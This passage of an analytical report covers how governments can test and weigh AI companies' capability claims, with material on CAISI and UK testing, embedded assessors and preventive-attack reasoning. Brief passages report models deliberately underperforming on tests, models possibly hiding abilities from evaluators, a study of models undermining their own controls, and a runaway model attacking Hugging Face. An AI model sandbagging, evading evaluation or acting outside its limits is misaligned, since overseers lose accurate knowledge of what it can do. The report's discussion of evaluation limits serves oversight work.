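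Agencies can also be tempted to set an estimate too low. An agency that was embarrassed by believing one company's hype may protect itself by giving the next claim a 5% chance, and leave ministers unprepared for a real advance. Farrell and Gibbons point out that rational listeners can disagree about which errors matter most. An estimate serves all of them only if the analyst leaves those preferences out of the number. Analysts who adjust the number to get the response they want have become interested sources themselves, and ministers who notice will start discounting what they say.

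## Can government testing before release correct public claims?

In the Tessaly example, a government laboratory's test changed the estimate much more than the company's announcement did. The United States and Britain run such tests on real models, often before their public release. The results have corrected some public claims and confirmed others, but companies decide which models to hand over and governments decide which results to publish.

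When DeepSeek's models caused alarm in January 2025, the US government had no test results of its own. That April, Fist (2025), a policy director at the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, told a House committee that the first American reaction "was informed only by DeepSeek's analysis of its capabilities". He asked for a team that could analyse foreign models before they made headlines, and suggested housing it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI, the government's testing centre within NIST, now does some of this work.

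### What American companies hand over

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that those agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced.

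The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use questions based on secret information.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions can reveal abilities that refusals would hide. If a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them regardless of difficulty, it will score about 30%. An analyst who saw only the 30% score would underestimate what the company, or a government working with it, could do with the model.

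NIST says one purpose of the agreements is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", so CAISI's results could directly inform an American judgement of who is ahead. But the May announcement gave only the number of evaluations. A foreign reader could conclude from it that the US government knew a good deal about unreleased models, but could not learn what the evaluations had found.

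An agreement with CAISI can help a company sell its models. CIO Dive quotes an industry analyst who told corporate technology buyers that the new agreements were a form of "political insurance" for them. But an agreement does not guarantee good relations with the rest of the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, when the company had been working with the testers for a year and a half.

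Trump's executive order of June 2026 set a timetable for the arrangement but did not make it compulsory. CGTN (2026) reports that the draft proposed up to 90 days of access before release, that companies pushed for 14, and that the final order set 30. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the government cannot use the framework to approve or block a launch. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the framework with a Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

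The order also makes part of the process secret. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that agencies must create classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the leading role the order gives the National Security Agency. A foreign analyst who learned that a model was covered would know only that it had passed a classified threshold.

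### What Britain gets to see

The UK AI Security Institute began testing frontier models in November 2023 and covered more than 30 systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Most of the leading developers are American companies that voluntarily give the institute access, even though it is part of a foreign government. It therefore depends on their goodwill at least as much as CAISI does.

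In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with both the American and the British institutes on its o3 model. It said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. Early versions help testers see how a model changes during development, but they can also cause confusion later, as an early version of Mythos did.

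The British institute can correct a particular company's claims when it publishes results for a named model, as it did in its evaluation of Mythos, which reported both what the model could do and where it failed. The institute's trends report combines results from many models and warns readers not to use it to compare specific models or developers. It can show that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, but not whether any one company had exaggerated.

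Other friendly governments have had to wait longer. PPC Land reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, almost two months after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had meanwhile refused the Chinese think tank that asked for access. Testing can therefore inform several governments, but the companies choose which ones, subject to any pressure from the US government.

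### An American test of a Chinese claim

No company can refuse a test of an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its capability "roughly" between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI published its assessment in July, about a month after the release.

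CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own rented servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or switch versions during the test. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings. It chose a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users.

Before drawing conclusions, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics. Without this check, a low score on a new test could have meant either that Z.ai had exaggerated or that CAISI had set the model up badly. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics benchmarks fell by 5–10% without a particular prompt supplied by Z.ai. By matching the company's figures, CAISI showed that it could get good performance from the model and that compression had not done much damage.

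The next table compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 on three of CAISI's benchmarks. The last column shows the gap between their scores divided by its standard error, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2.

| Benchmark | Were the tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 0.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 4.7 |
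| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 3.2 |

The science test was too easy to distinguish the five models in CAISI's table, which all scored between 90% and 96%. An observer with only those scores would have thought the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had caught up. But it was far behind on PortBench, a held-out benchmark that CAISI wrote, and also scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but its results did not support Z.ai's other claim.

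The table doesn't establish that Z.ai trained its model on the public tests, because the science test and PortBench differ in subject as well as in secrecy. SWE-Bench Verified helps to separate the effects of subject and secrecy, since it tests software, as PortBench does, but is public. On both software tests, Opus 4.8's odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2. The gap was about the same whether or not GLM-5.2 could have seen the questions, so contamination need not explain its weaker result on PortBench. The comparison is rough, because both models might have seen the public tasks.

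CAISI also put the models on a single scale with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time.

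On this scale, GLM-5.2 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. These lags are measured between public releases, so they exclude anything companies were keeping private. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model, so a different choice of benchmarks could change the lag for a model that is better at science than at software.

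Chinese companies don't always claim parity. DeepSeek said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. An American analyst who automatically discounted Chinese claims would have been wrong to treat this one like Z.ai's.

### CAISI's own interest in the result

A Chinese official would have good reason to treat CAISI as an interested source. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of AI chips. A finding that Chinese models lag suggests that the controls are working, and a finding that they have weak safeguards may deter foreign customers. CAISI reported both findings about GLM-5.2.

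The report also contains findings favorable to Z.ai. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models the agency had tested. CAISI could have omitted these findings if it only wanted to belittle a competitor.

Models can't have trained on PortBench because CAISI keeps it private, but this also prevents a Chinese laboratory from repeating the test. The strongest evidence against Z.ai's claim therefore arguably depends on trusting the American government. The public software benchmark also provides evidence against the claim, and other laboratories can run it. CAISI warns that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets. These differences could affect some models more than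 others.

CAISI could reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of PortBench now and the tasks when it retires the benchmark. Readers would have to wait until then to confirm that CAISI had not changed the tasks after publishing the hash. Anthropic used hashes in this way for the software flaws it withheld in April.

### Assessors inside the companies

Several companies began admitting private assessors in late 2026. In September, Amodei proposed placing external evaluators in the leading laboratories, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

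EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives examples of what Anthropic can remove, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, which gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse this power.

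The right to publish is a recent and important change. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, but readers could not tell whether the staff had removed anything. METR also warned that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it chose to handle the results, so even an outside test doesn't always produce one clear number.

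OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to the scheme. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

Two of the assessors have described their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers a four-month study by six people of whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

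Altman had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, though he praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and was glad the pilot had started at all.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. His evidence includes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

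METR is more independent financially. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic does not pay for the work and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. But UK AISI is one of METR's funders, so an analyst who finds the two in agreement should not assume they are unconnected, although funding is a much weaker link than a shared source.

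For an intelligence estimate, a more serious limit is that most of these assessors study whether models are safe, and few of the claims that worry a rival are about safety. There is some overlap, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined what Anthropic had written in February 2026 about AI speeding up its own research, which bears directly on how fast America's lead might grow. METR's reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and the company answered more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each conclusion that rested on private evidence, so an outside reader can tell which conclusions must be taken on trust but can't see the evidence.

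### The White House accord

Six companies promised outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026) and set no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

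| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

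The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. Companies will also hire their own auditors, who may want to keep their clients.

One purpose of the controls is to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could certify that a company had good controls without checking whether its newest model was as capable as its chief executive had said. The audits could still reveal false claims by accident, if auditors see how staff use a model and what goes wrong.

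Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord. His office is also responsible for American intelligence estimates, but the five commitments do not include giving audit findings to his analysts.

### Checking a result after publication

Some claims are easier to check after a company publishes them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that one paper described a new attack and three supported the security of some lattice systems. The proof checker Lean had verified the proofs.

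The main result was a faster method for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its initial assessment that the attack did not break the two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although a reader could easily have concluded that AI had broken the codes governments were adopting for the future. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new codes. NIST announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

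NIST was judging its own standards, so it had a reason to defend them. The panel's agreement makes NIST's statement more credible, and foreign cryptographers can read the papers themselves. Lean could confirm that the theorems were true, but people still had to work out which real systems they affected. This took only days because the papers were public and experts already knew the standards well.

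A second set of discoveries was much harder for outsiders to judge. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency said Anthropic's lattice papers were separate from unpublished findings about current cryptography. Those findings led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House task force and the six companies then repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

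A foreign government cannot check that reassurance. If the threat were immediate, American officials might say the same thing to prevent panic, or to exploit the weakness before others fixed it. Their public advice to switch faster is some evidence against the second motive, because foreign users who follow it will become harder to spy on.

### Abilities that tests miss

A test gives a lower limit on what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do at their best. One reason is that results depend on the scaffold, the software that supports the model. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic one. A company or spy agency with more time may find a better scaffold than the testers did.

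Outside testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used earlier versions internally for months. Apollo gives the example of a runaway OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

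A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The British institute found that models could sometimes do badly on purpose when testers told them to. It had not seen any model try this unprompted, but its report covers models released up to October 2025, and later ones are far more capable. A company could in principle train a model to hide an ability from a government it distrusted, although the testers might notice odd gaps in its scores.

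These problems weaken the evidence from a failed test more than the evidence from a passed one. In the Tessaly example, the estimated probability that Loom had the ability was 14% after the announcement, and Loom would pass the test with probability 0.9 if it had the ability and 0.1 if it didn't. A failure would cut the estimate to about 2%. If poor scaffolding or deliberate underperformance reduced the chance of a pass to 0.5 even when Loom had the ability, a failure would cut the estimate only to about 8%, while a pass would still raise it to 45%. An analyst should therefore give a failure less weight than a pass, provided that the test is hard to pass by cheating or luck.

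Testing cannot settle a forecast before its date, but repeated tests help show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The British institute warns that its trends are not forecasts, and a chief executive who predicts AGI in two years can always reply that the trend is about to change.

Testers may also never receive the model. A company that wants to hide a breakthrough may refuse to join a voluntary testing scheme, and one that wants to exaggerate may describe an internal model that nobody has tested. A refusal by a company that normally takes part is informative, but only to a government that knows about it.

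### What a rival can learn

When a test stays secret, the home government may learn much while its rival learns nothing. Even when testers publish their results, as they did with Mythos, the rival may be unable to check them because it lacks access to the model. A published result is therefore weaker evidence to a rival than to the government that ran the test. American officials who watched Loom pass would raise their estimate from 14% to 60%. Suppose a Chinese analyst who also starts at 14% thinks that Washington would publish a pass with probability 0.9 if Loom had the ability, and 0.3 if it didn't, because it might want to impress Beijing. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the analyst should raise the estimate only to 33%. Both governments could reason correctly from the same report and still disagree about how strong America was.

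A government can report every figure honestly and still mislead by releasing only the tests that suit it, much as a company can by publishing only its best variant's results. If an agency announced in advance which models and benchmarks it would report on, foreign readers would have less reason to suspect it of selective reporting.

Chinese testers can also start as CAISI did, by running GLM-5.2 on the public benchmarks with the settings CAISI disclosed and comparing the scores. They can do the same for any American model they can lawfully use. If the scores match, they have some reason to believe CAISI about PortBench, which they can't run. This check would show whether CAISI is competent and make careless or habitual exaggeration less likely, but it would not protect them from an agency that reported checkable results honestly in order to deceive them about a more important one.

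## Could company claims provoke a rival state?

A Chinese analyst who cannot check an American company's claim still has to tell leaders how much to worry about it. The most dangerous response to a mistaken answer would be preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A company's claim could lead to this only if the rival's leaders:

- hear the claim
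- believe it
- expect the company's government to control what the company has built
- expect that government to use it against them
- judge that acting now is better than waiting

### From a claim to an attack

Leaders of a major power will almost certainly hear about any important claim an AI company makes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American research institute IAPS, predicts that China will track American AI closely, partly because American security probably isn't good enough to keep Chinese spies out of AI projects. If so, Chinese intelligence may see a company's internal results as well as its publicity, and exaggerated claims may not mislead it for as long as they mislead investors.

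Whether leaders will believe what they hear is much less certain. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than influential Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that policymakers who have never dealt with such a technology will probably dismiss it as science fiction.

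Chinese military researchers treated a company's program as American power after AlphaGo. But Karl Mueller of RAND thinks Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington can control AGI built by a private laboratory. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Events in 2026 gave Beijing evidence for both views. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, but the Commerce Department was able to make the company shut off its best models within days of their release.

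Some executives have made the fourth step easier. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that AGI was meant for use against China. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that using AGI this way would be decisive. A country with well-protected nuclear weapons could still retaliate, because it could move its launchers unpredictably and add decoys, and because an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions.

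Even leaders who expected America to reach AGI first might prefer to wait rather than attack. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the pioneering work, steal the results and put them to use faster. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to copy.

### When does acting beat waiting?

In a simple model of the final choice, a state acts when the probability of a decisive loss, multiplied by the size of that loss, exceeds the harm it expects from acting. If that harm is 30% as large as the loss, the state acts when it puts the probability above 30%.

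In the Tessaly example, circular reporting raised an estimate from 14% to 46%. Suppose the estimate were a rival government's chance of suffering a decisive loss. The government would wait if it had the correct figure of 14% but attack if it had the mistaken 46%, even though both were based on the same announcement, so a sourcing mistake alone could start a conflict.

The two figures, however, are only estimates of the chance that the company has the ability. For the rival to suffer a decisive loss, the American government would also have to control the ability and use it decisively. If the rival put the combined chance of those later steps below about 65%, even the mistaken estimate would leave the chance of a decisive loss under the 30% threshold.

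The rule also assumes that an attack would work. If it might fail, the state has to divide the cost by the chance of success to find its threshold. The next table shows this calculation for three kinds of attack, using invented figures.

| Action | Cost, as a share of the loss | Chance that it works | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a company's training run | 1% | 10% | 10% |
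| Covert sabotage of a data centre's power supply | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 60% | 50% | Never |

With these figures, the sourcing mistake would make covert sabotage worthwhile for the rival, but not missile strikes. The cyberattack would be worthwhile even at the correct estimate of 14%. Mueller makes the same point without numbers, writing that some attacks on AI need so little investment that even a tiny chance of success may be enough. He adds that threats of retaliation work poorly against attackers who expect to stay hidden.

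The rule leaves out a state's option to wait for better evidence. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if it left a real threat alone and 30 if it attacked, an attack would certainly succeed, and the rival puts the chance that the threat is real at 46%. If it waits for a spy's report as reliable as the laboratory test of Loom, and attacks only if the report confirms the threat, its average loss falls from 30 to about 19, made up of 14 from attacks and 5 from real threats that the spy misses. Attacking at once is better only if a real threat has more than about a 39% chance of growing beyond reach during the delay.

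A claim with a date could be more provocative than a vague one, because a rival can infer from it roughly how long it has. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The subject of that claim matters too, because Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

Real leaders don't calculate like this, and they may not know the losses from an attack to within a factor of ten. Mueller observes that they usually avoid wars they know to be very risky, but that clever leaders with fairly good information have also started major wars through poor decisions. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of desperation.

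### Would states really attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, with attacks that could range from hacking that spoils a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading powers. They hope that fear of sabotage will keep every state from making such a bid.

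Fear of a rival's future power can make people consider a preventive attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so these cases are poor evidence that states carry out such attacks against major powers.

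If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, an exaggerated claim is dangerous because it can make an ordinary commercial project look like a bid for dominance. They recommend making data centres more transparent, which would help a rival tell the difference. Two of them have had a stake in how governments see AI, since Schmidt invests in the industry and Wang ran a company that sold to the Pentagon. Their argument might raise demand for AI in defence, but they also ask governments to accept that rivals may wreck the industry's most valuable assets.

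*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify a war, particularly as there is no obvious point at which to attack. These are strong objections to war, but they are weaker against a single act of sabotage, which needs neither hundreds of targets nor much certainty.

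*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes preventive war more or less likely. Patell and Guest describe the pair as the writers who think it least likely, at the opposite extreme from Hendrycks and his co-authors. Rendall and colleagues cite Burdette and Demelash in arguing that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". A data centre looks much less threatening than a missile base. The newsletter Import AI discusses a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and says the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

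The two sides therefore disagree less about logic than about what leaders will believe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the usual case for racing to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. A rival that accepted both assumptions would have a reason to attack. So an executive who tells US officials that the winner will dominate the world also gives Chinese leaders an argument for stopping the US from winning.

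Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who found little sign of a state-led Chinese effort to build AGI, worries that talk of a race could cause countries to start racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is against each country's interest, but accept that it may make sense for a country whose opponent is certain to race. So if American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they may start a programme, and Chinese officials who see it would then have a good reason to start one too. Altman's unsupported claim in 2017 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" could have started this process if officials had believed it.

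On present evidence, Burdette and Demelash's view of open war seems more convincing. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival to stop it from gaining powerful AI. But a successful covert attack might never become public, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence about sabotage.

### Milder responses

Governments can respond to a rival's claims in many ways without attacking. The table's examples come from earlier sections, except the one about less caution.

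| Response | Example | Part that company or promoters' claims played |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | The American computing programme of 1983 | Large: officials used Japan's promises to win money |
| Espionage | American allegations in July 2026 that Chinese firms stole AI technology | Unclear: a thief may want a working product whatever its maker says |
| Export controls | American limits on chip sales to China from October 2022 | Some: a commission with many industry members had called for controls |
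| Less caution | American resistance to new AI rules in 2026 | Some: officials cite the race with China |
| Preventive attack | None known | None known |

Less caution may be the most worrying of the observed responses. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had rejected new federal rules and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." Companies make the same argument, as Lehane did for OpenAI in 2025.

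Miles Brundage, who also wrote for the RAND collection, sees less caution inside the companies. By 2025, they typically gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier some had held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. An exaggerated claim by one company could therefore lead another to take a real risk, without either government doing anything.

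These responses can also make a later attack more likely. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, describes a "security dilemma", in which one state's defensive measures frighten another into taking its own. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't easily see what a rival has or why it wants it. Kreps considers this uncertainty more dangerous than AGI itself, and she wants governments and companies to make progress easier to observe. An exaggerated claim adds to the uncertainty even when nobody fully believes it.

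### Boasts that deter and alarms that dull

Exaggeration might sometimes prevent an attack. If a rival believes that America could already use AI to strike back hard, it will expect an attack to cost more. In the earlier example, raising the cost from 30% to 50% of the loss would deter even a government with the mistaken estimate of 46%.

Exaggerated claims can deter a rival only if they are about the present. Khrushchev claimed to have missiles already, so an American president had to consider that they might land on American cities. A company that predicts AGI in two years gives a rival state a future threat to worry about without giving it any more reason to fear retaliation today. Most of the boldest claims by AI executives are predictions, so they are more likely to provoke than to deter.

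A government may also believe its own country's companies too readily. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) that AI firms, defence contractors and military buyers all gain from exaggerating AGI. The dangers he lists include miscalculation based on high expectations for AI and long wars that AI fails to win. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at roughly zero, which is far more confident than the record of AI forecasting justifies, but his warning doesn't depend on that forecast. If leaders on both sides overrate their own AI, each side may expect to win a war.

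Repeated exaggeration can also lead a rival to discount a true claim. Suppose a rival's analysts know of ten occasions on which a company lacked some ability, and on three of them it falsely claimed to have it. With the figures from the Tessaly example, a new claim would raise their estimate of the probability that the company has the ability from 10% to 25%. If the company then makes ten more false claims, the analysts will have seen false claims in 13 of 20 cases, and the next claim will raise their estimate from 10% to only about 13%. Their reasoning is correct, but they will be poorly prepared if that claim is true.

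Something like this happened with Mythos, when critics recalled OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. Safety warnings could lose credibility too. Stan reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk called in September 2026 for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. Trump has called warnings of AI doom a hoax, and Bessent dismissed some of them as "alarmism without solutions". Past exaggeration may not be the reason, since Bessent complained that the companies offered no remedies. He also told executives who wanted regulation that they should slow down themselves.

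Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction have little reason to start a war over it, but may also ignore the danger of losing control of it. According to Import AI, this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI is powerful could increase the risk of war, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. An honest estimate that includes its uncertainty is still the better choice, because leaders who learn the truth suddenly, perhaps from a rival's success, would have less time to think.

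### What governments can do

Mueller advises the leading country to "avoid overselling the game-changing military and coercive potential of AGI" when its rival feels insecure. He admits that Washington has much less influence over how AGI is described than companies do, and that companies have strong reasons to oversell it to attract investment. A president can at least avoid publicly backing a company, unlike Trump, who announced Stargate at the White House.

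Officials can also publicly deny a claim, though a denial without evidence may achieve little. Suppose a rival's analysts put the probability that the claim is true at 46%. They think US officials would deny it with probability 0.8 if it were false and 0.6 if it were true, since the officials might want to hide a real advantage. A denial would then lower the estimate only to 39%, still above the 30% threshold. To bring it below 30%, the analysts would have to think a denial was about half as likely if the claim was true as if it was false.

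Showing where the claim came from would help more. If officials point out that five alarming reports all repeat one company's post, the rival's analysts can follow the links themselves. Those who had counted the reports as separate evidence would return to 14% without needing to trust Washington. Publishing a test that the rival can repeat also avoids the need for trust.

Patell and Guest propose a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States would convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Any penalty for breaking such a promise might be too small to matter, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A later president also might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.

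But the promise doesn't have to be completely convincing. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival thinks each is 60% likely, given the ones before it. The chance of disaster is then about 22%. If exaggerated claims raise the second probability, that the United States is on track, to 90%, the total rises to 32%, above the 30% threshold. Reassurance that lowers the third, that Washington would threaten the rival's survival, to 50% would bring the total back down to 27%. A government can therefore offset some of the effect of company claims without correcting them.

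A country can also make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Spare data centres and backup power would make sabotage less likely to work, so a rival would have to think the threat from AI more probable before sabotage seemed worthwhile. They would also frighten a rival less than new weapons would. Companies may resist the expense unless the government can persuade them that the danger of sabotage is real.

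The most direct remedy is to let a worried government ask its rival about a company's claim. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Five days later, after Trump met Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

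The dialogue could do more than the channel to correct exaggerated claims. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant partly to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the two sides would share methods for testing models. If Chinese analysts knew how American testers worked, they could better judge a published score for a model they could not use.

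The channel, by contrast, deals with serious incidents, and a company's announcement isn't one. Chinese officials alarmed by a claim would need an agreed way to ask about it, and American officials would need permission to answer without revealing secrets. Washington might not want to reassure them, since Stan reports that Trump said soon after the summit that he did not want an AI safety deal with China. Chinese officials would also have to consider that the answer might be false. But a false answer to a direct question could damage a channel that both countries may need in an emergency, so it would harm Washington more than a misleading press release harms a company.
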